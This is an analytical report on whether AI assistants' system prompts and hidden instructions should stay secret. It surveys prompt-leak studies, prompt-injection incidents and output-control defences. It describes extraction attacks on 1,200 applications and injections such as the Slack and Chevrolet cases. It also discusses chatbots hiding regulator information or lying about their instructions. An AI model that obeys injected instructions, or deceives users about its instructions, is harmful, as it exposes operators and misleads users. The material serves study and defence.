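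The timing was much worse. Monitors that concentrated on the agent's actions raised their first flag in the right period in only 33% to 50% of harmful conversations. Nearly all the other first flags came too early, often because the monitor flagged a preparatory step that was harmless by itself. Most of the models tested as monitors flagged 28% to 48% of conversations even though the agent refused as soon as the request became harmful. Monitoring whole conversations clearly finds more misuse, but with a false alarm budget of 10%, which is 200 times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's newer classifier refuses.

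### Unsafe content and system information

Both kinds of disclosure depend on what the recipient could already find out. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks starts from how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Its example is Log4Shell, a famous software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been severe. The same output today would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Brown and colleagues use a weak model as the baseline, and Glukhov and colleagues use p_before. For the insurer, the baseline is what it has already published.

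Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous no matter which application gives them, so Anthropic can write one constitution, train one classifier and use it for millions of conversations. But an insurer's approval limit is sensitive only if that insurer keeps it private, so nobody outside the company can write the policy, and the company has only one prompt to make training examples from.

Who is asking also matters more for system information than for unsafe content. A claims examiner at the insurer may need to know the limit, while a customer perhaps should not. Identity matters for some unsafe content too. Anthropic, for example, lets verified life scientists use its models with looser biology safeguards. But the developer can set those rules once for everyone, whereas each operator has to decide which of its own staff and customers may see its system information.

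The remedies for unsafe content therefore don't carry over easily. When a classifier flags a biology question to Fable 5, Anthropic passes the question to Claude Opus 5, which has less knowledge of dangerous biology. Passing a question about the approval limit to a weaker model would achieve nothing if that model received the same system prompt. A general answer often works well for unsafe content, but a general answer about the approval limit, such as "small claims go through automatically", would give a fraudster most of the useful information.

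A refusal is usually acceptable when someone asks for help with a weapon, because it reveals little beyond the fact that the subject is dangerous. But when an insurer's AI system says "I can't discuss the approval limit", it confirms that the insurer has one. Fairoze and colleagues also showed that refusing to state a secret does not keep it safe.

Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt. It says this is not a cybersecurity risk, and it publishes the prompts itself.

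## The view that users should be able to learn what the system has been told

The fourth view is that users should be able to learn what the operator has told the system. These instructions shape the assistant's answers, so hiding them from users can do harm, just as leaking hidden material can. An output control that hides them may protect the operator while harming users.

### How instructions change answers

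*Prompt Governance?* (2026) notes that "must" and "should" signal different degrees of obligation and can affect how a model responds. Even an instruction to "be helpful" involves a judgment about whose idea of help counts.

Some instructions have obvious effects on a model's answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models' behaviour, includes an example about affirmative action. By default, the model gives no opinion of its own and offers to present several perspectives. If a developer tells it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, it argues against the policy. OpenAI generally allows this but acknowledges that the user may not know the developer changed the default.

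A user who reads that argument can at least see that it takes a side. Omissions are harder to notice. If an operator tells an assistant not to mention something, its answer can be entirely true and still leave the user worse off. Researchers can look for such gaps by questioning the assistant, but they first have to guess what might be missing, whereas reading the instructions would show them what the assistant was told to leave out.

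OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it trusts that developers who restrict users too much will be less competitive. But users can't leave over a restriction they don't know about, so the same reasoning supports disclosing restrictions to them.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI makes a similar case for publishing its own rules. It says people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does so that they can challenge unfairness, and that a public standard helps them tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a deliberate choice. Both reasons apply at least as well to system prompts, which govern the particular application someone is using.

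### The notes in WhatsApp's help pages

Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, reported that WhatsApp's help pages contained text for an AI system that never appeared on screen, including written instructions to omit information. Saltman's company, Redact, which sells software for deleting personal data, found the first notes on October 8. It then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre and counted 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them.

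One of the notes concerned people who want to delete their account but have lost their phone or number. WhatsApp allows deletion only from inside the app on the user's main phone, so these people have to wait. It deletes deactivated accounts after 30 days and inactive ones generally after 120 days, or 365 days in the US. The visible page explained this, and the hidden note repeated the waiting periods. The note also contained instructions for the chatbot not to recommend contacting "any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority", and not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually or that the user could try another phone with an active number.

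A second note applied once a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. The chatbot was then not to discuss WhatsApp's liability or cite its terms and privacy policy. It was also not to cite privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even if the user had brought them up. It was to refer the user to a legal professional.

WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe is more open. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out that the policy informs users they can complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another competent authority. Article 77 of the GDPR gives them that right.

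WhatsApp, which Meta owns, told WIRED magazine that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug, now fixed, had made them appear in the help pages. A spokesperson said the company wants these chatbots to focus on giving good advice about using WhatsApp, not legal advice. The notes were still on the pages late on October 15 and were gone by early on October 18. Removing them from public pages doesn't by itself change what the chatbot receives.

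The spokesperson's explanation fits the second note fairly well, since a company has good reason to stop a chatbot from interpreting the law. It fits the first note poorly, because telling a locked-out user that a regulator exists isn't legal advice, whether the information comes from a chatbot or a privacy policy.

Redact read the instructions but not the chatbot's answers, so it is not known whether the chatbot ever followed the notes. Most of the 102 blocks were routine, and a few of them protected users, such as an order never to suggest entering a false age. Redact also has a commercial interest in complaints about deletion, though anyone can check the text of the note about lost phones against copies in the Internet Archive.

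The public learned of the notes from web pages, so a control on the chatbot's answers would not have caught the disclosure. An answer that obeyed the first note would not tell the user about the regulator, but it would pass every check in the previous sections because it would contain no credentials, hidden wording or dangerous content.

### What developers publish

According to *Prompt Governance?*, most model developers keep their system prompts confidential, and many models are instructed to refuse requests for them. Anthropic publishes Claude's prompts, and xAI published those for its chatbot Grok after controversies over its answers in 2025. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that companies sometimes disclose their prompts after public pressure.

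OpenAI publishes the Model Spec but not its system instructions. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guidance page from the University of California, San Francisco, lists security and misuse among the reasons. OpenAI sometimes describes changes to these instructions. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality, meant to make the model more conversational and better at adapting its tone. Users could learn the purpose of the change but couldn't check it against the prompt's text.

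OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. Outsiders could check that promise more easily if they could read the messages.

Users can't learn everything from a published system prompt, however. A model developer can publish only its own instructions. If the travel insurer built its assistant on Claude, customers would learn nothing about the insurer's approval rule from Anthropic's published prompt. Instructions can also be outside the system prompt. WhatsApp's were in help pages, and if its chatbot retrieves those pages only when needed, WhatsApp could publish the whole system prompt without revealing the notes. Operators can rewrite instructions at any time, so a published copy may soon be out of date.

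### From declining to lying

A model asked about its hidden instructions can decline to repeat them, describe them in general terms, deny that they exist or lie about their content. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec covers all four responses. OpenAI had clarified its language on confidentiality in September 2025. Its release notes for the December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no further changes to the confidentiality rules, though the August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

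| What the assistant does | How the insurer's assistant might do it | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to repeat the prompt | "I can't do that. Can I help with your claim?" | The normal response to a request for the text |
| Describes it in general terms | "I can help you make a claim, but I can't give legal advice." | Usually acceptable for facts such as identity, abilities, model family and available tools |
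| Denies that it exists | "I have no instructions." | Wrong by default; the model should neither confirm nor deny that confidential instructions exist |
| Lies about its content | "There is no limit on automatic approval." | Wrong by default; a last resort, mainly for instructions explicitly marked confidential |

OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service agent who has studied a training manual. The agent uses the manual to answer questions but doesn't hand it over, or even disclose that it exists, without permission.

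The model also has to avoid misleading people about what it is doing. Suppose a developer requires metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres, which tells the user about the restriction without revealing the developer's wording. OpenAI counts giving kilometres without comment as misleading.

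This rule has a large exception. If a developer explicitly marks an instruction as confidential, the model may apply it without telling the user. If a company gave one of OpenAI's models an order like WhatsApp's and marked it confidential, the rule would not require the model to mention it. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some forms of intentional deception, but OpenAI can't enforce them until someone finds the instruction.

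OpenAI's ban on lying is only a default, so developers can override it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company builds a bot on GPT-4 and tells it not to admit this. When a user asks, the approved answer is that the bot isn't sure. OpenAI adds that misleading people this way may break its usage policies.

For cases where confidentiality and honesty conflict, OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst:

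1. giving a good answer;
2. refusing to answer;
3. lying by omission;
4. lying outright;
5. revealing confidential information.

Someone who believes users should be able to learn what the system has been told would at least want to swap the last two in OpenAI's order. The order makes more sense given side channels. A model that refuses every question about which words its instructions contain reveals nothing by refusing. But a model would normally answer a question such as whether it recognises a phrase, so refusing only when the phrase is in the prompt would confirm the guess, much as the blocked statements gave away the email-drafting assistant's word limit. To avoid this, the model has to act as if it had never seen the phrase.

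OpenAI considers these cases extremely unlikely in normal use, and forbids lying to protect instructions that are only implicitly confidential. If a developer has not marked a ban on a certain word as confidential and a user asks whether the model may use that word, the model should say no. Still, the earlier example shows that complete secrecy about text in the context can require lying. An operator can avoid this conflict by keeping the secret out of the context, which OWASP advises because it doesn't regard a prompt as secret.

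### The operator's reasons

Operators have better reasons for keeping a prompt confidential than hiding an embarrassing instruction. A prompt can be commercially valuable or dangerous to reveal. OpenAI notes that a detailed policy against revealing hazardous information may itself contain that information. The insurer's limit isn't hazardous in that way, but a fraudster could use it. Companies also don't usually publish their call-centre manuals, and few customers feel deceived by that.

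The comparison with manuals is only partly reassuring. Hundreds of employees may read a manual, and any of them can object to an improper order or report it. Perhaps only a few people read a chatbot's instructions, so fewer can object to or report an improper one.

The other reasons for secrecy are sound, but they apply only to particular passages of a prompt. WhatsApp's instruction not to recommend a regulator had no obvious value to a competitor and wouldn't have helped anyone attack the chatbot. An operator who wants to keep a whole prompt secret would need a reason that also covers such instructions, or evidence that publishing prompts has led to harm.

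However, it is unclear how much most users would gain from reading a prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?*, which studies users' views, notes a lack of evidence about what people want to know and when transparency serves their interests. A customer with a missing suitcase probably doesn't want to read 800 words of instructions, but may well want to know what the assistant won't help with.

### Disclosing purpose and limits

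An obvious compromise is for operators to disclose an assistant's purpose and limits while withholding the exact text and any credentials. The insurer could write on its website:

"This assistant helps customers make claims and can pay them once they are approved. It does not give legal advice. We approve some claims automatically, and our staff review the rest."

The WhatsApp case shows where this could fail. The company could accurately say that its chatbot helps with WhatsApp and doesn't give legal advice, which is roughly what the spokesperson said. But a locked-out user still wouldn't know that the chatbot had been instructed not to recommend a regulator.

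A description therefore has to be specific about the limits that matter to users. OpenAI's definition of lying by omission covers deliberately withholding information "that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". An operator could use this to test each hidden rule by asking whether users who knew about it would see their options differently. WhatsApp's users would, because someone who knows that the chatbot won't discuss regulators can look for a regulator elsewhere.

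The test can give different results for two rules in the same prompt. Suppose the insurer adds an instruction not to mention the insurance ombudsman to customers whose claims it has rejected. The insurer can reasonably keep the 2,000-euro approval limit secret, because an honest customer who doesn't know the limit should still get the same payment. But it should disclose the ombudsman instruction, because a customer who doesn't know about the ombudsman may lose money that the insurer owes them. The insurer would probably rather delete the instruction than admit to it, and this pressure to remove such instructions is one of the main benefits of openness.

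The compromise still relies on the insurer to describe its rules honestly, because customers can't compare the description with the prompt. An auditor or regulator could make that comparison confidentially. *Who Controls the Conversation?* says some governments already require AI vendors to disclose system prompts for compliance. An auditor would also need to see the rest of the hidden context, including any notes in retrieved pages, and to check again when the operator changes it. Auditing takes more work than publishing the prompt, but it keeps the prompt from competitors and fraudsters.

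### The insurer's five answers

Answer D contains the API key. The control should block it under this view too, because customers learn nothing from the key about how the insurer treats them.

Answer C gives the name and arguments of `pay_claim`. Customers benefit from knowing that the assistant can pay a claim and needs a policy number, an amount and a bank account. They have no use for the function's name, so the control could remove it and keep the rest.

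Answer B reveals the approval limit, which the compromise allows the insurer to withhold. The control could replace the answer with the website's statement that the insurer approves some claims automatically. That statement is true and doesn't hint to a fraudster that size matters, as "small claims go through automatically" would. Saying that staff review every claim would also protect the limit, but it would be a lie.

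The compromise doesn't settle whether to allow answer E, which tells a customer that a claim for 1,900 euros would be approved at once. Openness should let customers learn how the insurer will treat their claims, but an outsider could work out the limit for immediate approval by asking about seven invented claims. The insurer could decline to predict the outcome of any claim until the customer submits it, and tell customers that this is its policy. This would be less convenient for honest customers, but it wouldn't mislead them.

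Answer A should go through unchanged: "I'm the insurer's claims assistant. I can help you make a claim." Customers need this information to know what they are talking to and whether it can help them. The insurer would be willing to publish it on its website, so blocking it would not hide anything from an attacker.

A control could still easily block it. The assistant would most naturally introduce itself by repeating its role description, so A may share more wording with the prompt than B does. If the control treats that overlap as a leak, a customer who asks what the assistant is for will get a refusal, and may reasonably wonder whether the insurer is hiding something.

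## What deployed applications have disclosed and what harm followed

Disagreements about disclosure are often about whether leaked system information does any harm when it contains no credentials. In its 2025 entry, OWASP assumes that such leaks are usually harmless, while companies that guard their prompts assume otherwise. Researchers have counted leaks in thousands of applications, but they know far less about what happened afterwards.

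### Leaks from 1,200 applications

For *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yong Yang of Zhejiang University and colleagues tested 200 public applications on each of six commercial platforms. Two of the platforms, OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe, mainly host applications that consist of little more than a system prompt. The other four, owned by ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, also let developers add tools and workflows. The researchers chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category.

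A program then sent each application a set of extraction queries that were already public, using the same interface as any customer. It repeated each query ten times and recorded the answers. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) leaked their system prompts. The rate ranged from 81% to 93.5% across platforms, which the paper identifies only by letter.

Each platform contributed 200 applications regardless of its size, so 89% is not an estimate of the rate among LLM applications in general. Hobbyists and small companies probably built many of the sampled applications. An insurer with its own security team might do better, but the sample provides no way to estimate how much better.

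### Real prompts and invented ones

A model that someone asks for its instructions may write some that it never received. If an application's real prompt is two lines about planning trips, the model can easily expand them into a page of sensible travel advice that looks like a system prompt. Yang and colleagues did not have the originals, so they could not simply compare texts. They confirmed leaks in two ways:

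- If they could contact the developer, they described what they had found and asked whether it was the system prompt.
- Otherwise, they repeated the same query ten times. If text with a consistent meaning came back at least seven times, two researchers reviewed the records separately, and both had to agree that it was a leak.

Repeating the extraction helps because an invented prompt is likely to change between attempts, while a copied one mostly stays the same. But a model can also produce the same invented prompt repeatedly. The Llama model that Jiang and colleagues attacked wrote prompt-like answers even when it had no prompt. Two reviewers can't rule out invention if neither has seen the original prompt, so a developer's confirmation is much better evidence than seven matching answers.

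The rule also misses some real leaks. A query that gets the prompt half the time has only a 17% chance of working in at least seven of ten attempts, so the researchers would usually not count it. An attacker who made the same ten attempts would almost certainly get the prompt at least once. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 89%, but it would fall below half only if more than 460 of the confirmed leaks were mistakes.

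### What the leaked prompts contained

| Content of the leaked prompt | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Task logic: what the application does and the rules it follows | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as how it calls tools and with which parameters | 5.1% | 54 |
| Knowledge-base content, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| The developer's personal data, such as a telephone number or home address | 2.9% | 31 |
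| Access secrets, such as API keys | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal defence rules | 0.8% | 8 or 9 |

One prompt can appear in several rows. But even if the last five rows had no prompts in common, they would add up to only 15.1%, so at least 900 or so of the applications leaked task logic and nothing else on the list. Whether those leaks matter depends almost entirely on how useful task logic is to a competitor or an attacker.

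The study found 1,064 cases of disclosure if any reconstruction of the hidden text counts and the developers wanted their prompts protected, but about 17 if only credentials count. The second figure may be slightly too high, because the category of access secrets includes private service addresses and system identifiers, which don't necessarily give anyone access. OWASP would add any application that used its prompt as a security control, but none of the rows counts those.

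A filter for personal data would have had something to catch in about 31 of the 1,064 prompts.

The internal defence rules are the smallest category. Most came from a single platform and described how the underlying model should resist jailbreaks and prompt injection. If many applications on a platform rely on the same rules, one badly protected application can reveal them for all the others, and its developer may not know the rules are there.

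### How much an instruction to keep quiet can help

About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions not to disclose the prompt, so there is a limit to how effective those instructions can have been. Yang and colleagues attribute their failure to the model's attention drifting away from them as it writes.

Even if all 136 applications that did not leak had such an instruction, about 553 of the 689 applications with one, or 80%, leaked anyway. If fewer of the 136 had it, the share that leaked was higher. A developer may still want to include the instruction, since it takes only one sentence, but should expect it to fail against someone who tries several known queries.

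### How the platforms rated the leaks

All six platforms acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and gave the researchers some recognition through their bounty programmes. The other four assigned no formal severity rating. OpenAI's public policy is that model safety issues fit poorly into a bug bounty programme because developers can't fix them directly as separate bugs.

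These ratings show that two large companies take prompt leaks fairly seriously. But the ratings are judgments about possible damage and don't document any actual damage.

### Other counts of leaks

Two other studies found similar rates. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites work by Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025) on 14,904 custom GPTs, which are applications that people build on ChatGPT. They found that 92.2% were vulnerable to system-prompt extraction. The sample covers only one company's ecosystem but is twelve times as large as Yang's.

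Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested models instead of applications in an audit they call Nevan. It covered the 363 text models in the catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. The researchers gave each model a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an instruction to protect it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to get the code.

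| Study | Tested | What counted as a leak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1,200 applications on six platforms | The system prompt, confirmed by the developer or by repetition and two reviewers | 1,064 (89%) |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 14,904 custom GPTs | Vulnerability to system-prompt extraction | 92.2% |
| Zoppi Serpa and colleagues | 363 models | The exact code, at least once | 296 (82%) |

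Nevan avoids mistaking invented prompts for real ones, because a model has practically no chance of guessing a random code of that length. Of the 67 models that did not reveal the code, 50 were still pending and the researchers had discarded 17, so the audit did not establish that any of them is secure. A single success counted against a model, so the 82% describes what a persistent attacker can eventually get, and a model in that group might refuse almost every request. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues caution that a meaningless code may not be a good stand-in for obviously sensitive data. The tests used no output control, which could have blocked any answer containing the exact code.

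All three studies looked for the system prompt or for something placed in it. An application can pass such a test and still disclose a lot. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a security test of an unreleased customer-support assistant that kept its system prompt hidden but revealed its tool calls, internal documents and safety labels. Tool results and retrieved documents also change with each conversation, so an output control can't find them by searching for one fixed text.

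### Harm that the disclosure caused

To say that a disclosure caused harm is to claim that the harm would not have happened if the information had stayed hidden. The mapping-service key in the travel planner's prompt is the clearest case, because an attacker who read it could use it without exploiting another weakness, and blocking the answer would have kept it safe. But Yang and colleagues describe only potential abuse of the exposed key, and did not find a developer who had been charged unexpectedly.

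Their paper also summarises a reported vulnerability in Windsurf, an AI coding assistant. Attackers could use what they learned from its leaked prompt to misuse a tool for reading web addresses and extract configuration files, where developers often keep keys. The leak helped, but proper protection on the tool would have blocked this route even for an attacker who had read the whole prompt. Hiding the prompt might have delayed an attack, but the tool would still have been vulnerable, and attackers could have learned about it some other way, perhaps just by asking.

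CVE-2024-5184 is a publicly known software flaw (CVE numbers identify such flaws) in an email assistant. Carefully written messages could make the assistant reveal its system prompt. They could also bypass the controls on what it executed, which could expose data. Both were possible because the assistant followed an outsider's instructions, so an output control that blocked the prompt would not have stopped the bypass. The case is often useful as a warning about prompt injection, but it is poor evidence that knowing the prompt does harm.

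An older test has the same problem. In 2023, Liu and colleagues attacked 36 commercial applications with a method called HouYi. They found 31 vulnerable, and ten vendors confirmed the flaws. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list the consequences as stolen prompts and unrestricted use of the model. Unrestricted use costs the operator money, but an outsider who can redirect the model can run up that bill without stealing the prompt.

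Some well-known incidents did not involve disclosure of a prompt. In 2023, a customer told a Chevrolet dealership's sales bot to agree with anything the customer said, and it accepted an offer of one dollar for a new car. In 2024, researchers showed that a message planted in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI leak data from private channels. Both incidents, which Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list, show that a lot can go wrong when a model follows instructions from the wrong person, even if its own instructions stay secret.

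Commercial harm is harder to document, partly because a competitor that copied a prompt would have no reason to disclose it. Even if a leaked prompt is enough to clone an application, the clone may not take any of its customers. The OpenEvidence lawsuits ended without a final judgment.

The cases documented so far support the narrow view on credentials. They also make it plausible that disclosure helps attackers who can exploit another fault, though none measures how much it helps.

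### The incident data behind OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP's latest list draws on a large collection of incidents rather than individual cases, but according to Invicti, the incidents counted for only one-quarter of the final ranking. A vote by practitioners counted for the rest. ReversingLabs reports that the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI, and built classifiers to sort them. Of those records, 6,639 contained enough detail.

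Hidden context exposure came eighth, but it could have ranked high or low on incidents, because the vote counts three times as much as the incident data. Prompt injection finished first, although it would have fallen out of the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Misinformation ranked near the top on incidents and near the bottom in the vote, and finished seventh.

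Even the category's position on incidents alone would need careful interpretation, because some incidents fit more than one category. Invicti notes that credentials in the context also count as sensitive information disclosure, a separate category that came second. If the classifiers put leaked keys there, the worst leaks of hidden context would not count toward the eighth-placed category. An incident like the one with the email assistant could reasonably be classified as prompt injection. The eighth-placed category might then contain mostly disputed cases, those without credentials or another obvious fault. Its incident record would be unusually interesting to anyone who could read the individual entries, but not to anyone who saw only the ranking.

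A record in a vulnerability database also doesn't mean that anyone suffered a loss. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an open dataset, uses the word "incident" broadly. It includes real attacks, but also disclosed vulnerabilities, demonstrations by researchers, findings from security testers, and an entry for each type of attack in a popular testing tool. Such a dataset is useful for learning what can go wrong, but counting its entries would not show how much harm each kind of weakness has done.

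Leaks that did no visible damage are probably missing from the record too. Someone who extracts a prompt leaves behind a slightly odd conversation, which the operator may never read. OWASP explains the low number of prompt-injection incidents by saying that companies work hard to prevent them. That would not explain a low number of prompt leaks, since most of the applications that researchers have tested do leak. If leaks turned out to be rare in the record, the likelier reasons would be that nobody noticed them or thought them worth reporting, or that little came of them. These reasons have very different implications for an operator, who can't tell from the count alone which of them applies.

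The incident data gives some support to OWASP's advice about permissions. Excessive agency, meaning that a model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, rose from sixth to third. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said this is the risk where expert opinion most clearly matches the incidents. The Windsurf case involved a similar fault, in which a tool could do more than it should have.

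### An untested assumption

OWASP's 2026 view of exposure as an amplifier is hard to judge without measurements. Respan (2026), which sells tools for testing and monitoring LLM applications, summarises the definition: exposure becomes relevant to security when it reveals secrets, trust boundaries or policy logic that materially increase what an attacker can do.

The idea that exposure amplifies attacks is a reasonable description of the Windsurf case, and it can be tested. If it is right, people who know an application's hidden instructions should succeed more often, or sooner, than people who don't. No published experiment seems to have given one group of attackers the instructions, withheld them from a comparable group, and set both the same harmful task. The probing that Meiri describes suggests that attackers find the instructions useful, but they may look for them even when they could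 succeed without them.

Kaneko and Baldwin come closest. They found that attackers needed far fewer queries if they could see the model's written reasoning. Some of these attacks were attempts to get past safety restrictions, so information that operators often hide clearly helped. But reasoning shows how the model responded to the latest attempt, which lets an attacker adjust the next one, while a system prompt stays the same. Reading the system prompt may mostly help an attacker plan, and may add little for one who already gets useful reactions from the model.

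Public collections on the code-sharing site GitHub contain leaked system prompts from Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products, including details of their tools. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues report that the collections have over 137,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. Their entry classifies the collections as a data leak but doesn't link them to any attack or copied product. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts voluntarily.

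If a prompt gave attackers a decisive advantage, these products would be among the first places to look for the damage. The lack of a well-known case is weak evidence against the strongest claims of harm, because a company investigating an attack may not know whether the attacker read its prompt on GitHub. The companies in the collections may also protect their models better than the average developer on an application platform does. And Anthropic, unlike a developer whose prompt leaks, can decide what to put in a prompt knowing that it will publish it.

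### An experiment that could settle the matter

Researchers could measure amplification with the travel insurer's assistant, using test accounts and no real money. The attackers' goal would be to get the assistant to pay a claim that it should have sent to a human examiner. Every attacker would have the same time and the same number of messages, but the researchers would randomly divide them into four groups:

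1. The first would get only what the insurer says on its website.
2. The second would also get the names and arguments of the tools.
3. The third would get the complete system prompt, without any credentials.
4. The fourth would get a convincing but false prompt, to check whether any detailed document helps by giving people ideas.

The researchers would run the whole experiment on two versions of the assistant. In one, the claims software enforces the approval limit and checks each payment. In the other, those rules exist only as sentences in the prompt. With invented figures, the results for the first and third groups might look like this:

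| Version of the assistant | Success with the website only | Success with the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Software enforces the rules | 2% | 2% |
| Only the prompt contains the rules | 20% | 30% |

That result would mean disclosure makes an existing fault worse but has no effect when the fault is absent. Following OWASP's advice to fix the fault would then be enough to prevent this kind of harm. If success in the first row instead rose from 2% to 8%, the insurer would have a reason to hide the rules even after moving them into software.

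The experiment also needs a task that attackers could complete even when the limit is correctly enforced, such as submitting false claims small enough to pass without review. The full prompt would almost certainly help them do this. It would be useful to measure how long the first group took to find the limit by asking questions. If that took ten minutes, keeping the limit secret would delay a fraudster by about ten minutes.

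Most applications leak their prompts to people who try to extract them, so a real attacker who lacks the prompt can often get it. In the main task, too, the researchers should let some members of the first group attempt an extraction and count the time against their allowance. Otherwise, the experiment would compare people who know the prompt with people who don't, although real attackers may soon learn it.

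The researchers would need about 290 independent attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more to show that the effect differs between the two versions. They would also need to test more than one application, since the insurer's prompt may be unusually helpful or unhelpful to attackers. LeakBench, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from real system prompts, could supply more prompts. AI agents could make most of the attempts, as one did in the Nevan audit, with a smaller number of human attackers to check that the results also hold for people.

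Commercial harm needs a separate test, in which two teams of developers could each try to copy an application, one with its prompt and the other with only a customer's access. Customers would then use both copies without knowing which was which, and the difference in quality would show what the leak is worth to a competitor. That difference might be small, because output2prompt could often produce a workable substitute from ordinary answers, though it might be large for a prompt whose exact wording took months to refine.

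## Whether a control can recognise disclosure without spoiling ordinary answers

An operator needs a control that can detect whatever it counts as disclosure. The control can fail by missing leaks or by blocking or replacing harmless answers. A control that blocked everything would never miss a leak, so a low leakage score means little without a measure of how the control affected ordinary conversations.

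### Leakage and usefulness on LeakBench

LeakBench, the benchmark in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, measures both whether a control recognises disclosure and whether it spoils ordinary answers. It has 50 system prompts from public collections and, for each of three small open models, 200 queries meant to extract a prompt. It also has about 5,000 ordinary queries, roughly 100 per prompt, that fit the task the prompt describes.

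Yang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 give two scores from 1 to 10. The leakage score measures how closely the answer to a hostile query matches the system prompt, so lower is better. The usefulness score measures how well the answer to an ordinary query follows the prompt and helps the user, so higher is better. Each cell below gives leakage first, then usefulness.

| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
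|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to disclose the prompt | 4.73 / 7.29 | 6.14 / 7.64 | 5.76 / 6.64 |
| Four other additions to the prompt | 5.37–6.08 / 7.11–7.63 | 5.63–7.09 / 7.13–7.59 | 5.25–6.39 / 6.00–7.09 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 / 3.99 | 5.85 / 5.57 | 2.53 / 4.45 |
| PromptObfuscation (prompt encoded as vectors) | 1.14 / 4.34 | 1.12 / 5.34 | not tested |
| SysVec (prompt encoded as vectors) | 1.08 / 3.98 | 1.11 / 4.36 | 1.95 / 4.13 |

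The four other additions include a decoy prompt for attackers to find and a limit on how much text the model may quote. None does much better than a plain instruction. With any of the five, the assistant stays useful but still reveals a lot of the prompt in response to hostile queries. The two vector methods nearly stop the leaks but make the assistant two or three points less useful. PromptKeeper does worst on Llama-3.1-8B, where it leaks almost as much as a plain instruction and makes the answers about two points less useful.

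These averages don't show operators how leakage was spread across attacks. A leakage score of 5.85 could mean that 54% of attacks recovered the whole prompt and the rest got nothing, or that every attack recovered about half. The results also don't include an undefended model on the same queries, so they show how the defences compare but not how much each one reduces usefulness.

### Why PromptKeeper flags harmless answers

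PromptKeeper, which treats unusually predictable answers as likely leaks, did much better in other tests. Jiang and colleagues used the same Llama model and found that attackers' score on a 100-point scale of shared phrases fell from 31.0 to 1.2, barely above the 0.3 they scored with no prompt. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, attacks on four models protected by PromptKeeper recovered the complete prompt at most 3% of the time.

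The findings on leakage may disagree because LeakBench's hostile queries are harder. LeakBench has 200 per model, including some optimised by software, while Jiang and colleagues used 16. Nobody seems to have run both test sets on the same installation of PromptKeeper, so the disagreement remains open.

The loss of usefulness is easier to explain. Jiang and colleagues fit PromptKeeper's no-prompt curve to answers to a single request for short example questions. Those answers resemble one another, so their average log-likelihoods lie close together. Ordinary users make more varied requests, and the answers vary more in predictability. For example, a model's confirmation that it has received a claim is much more predictable than its advice on wording a complaint. Yang and colleagues attribute the false alarms on LeakBench to this variety.

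In the earlier invented example, both curves had a standard deviation of 0.25, and the cut-off flagged about 6% of harmless answers. If the standard deviation of real harmless answers is 0.5 instead, the same cut-off flags 22% of them. To get back to 6%, the operator would have to raise the cut-off so far that the test missed nearly half of all leaks.

PromptKeeper replaces flagged answers with generic ones, so a customer of the travel insurer who asked how to claim for a delayed flight could get general advice about travel insurance instead of the insurer's procedure. The customer may not realise anything is missing.

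### Prompts encoded as vectors

A model first converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers. In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024), Pape and colleagues replace the system prompt with a "soft prompt", a series of vectors that don't correspond to any text. They adjust the numbers until the model answers a set of sample questions as it did with the original prompt. An attacker who extracted the soft prompt could not read it. SysVec, by Cao and colleagues, works similarly but inserts its vectors partway through the model's layers.

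Both methods leak so little because they take sensitive text out of the context, as OWASP advises. Their weakness is that they learn the prompt's effects from examples. If the insurer's prompt has a rule about customers who mention a bereavement, but no sample question mentions one, nothing in the training preserves the rule.

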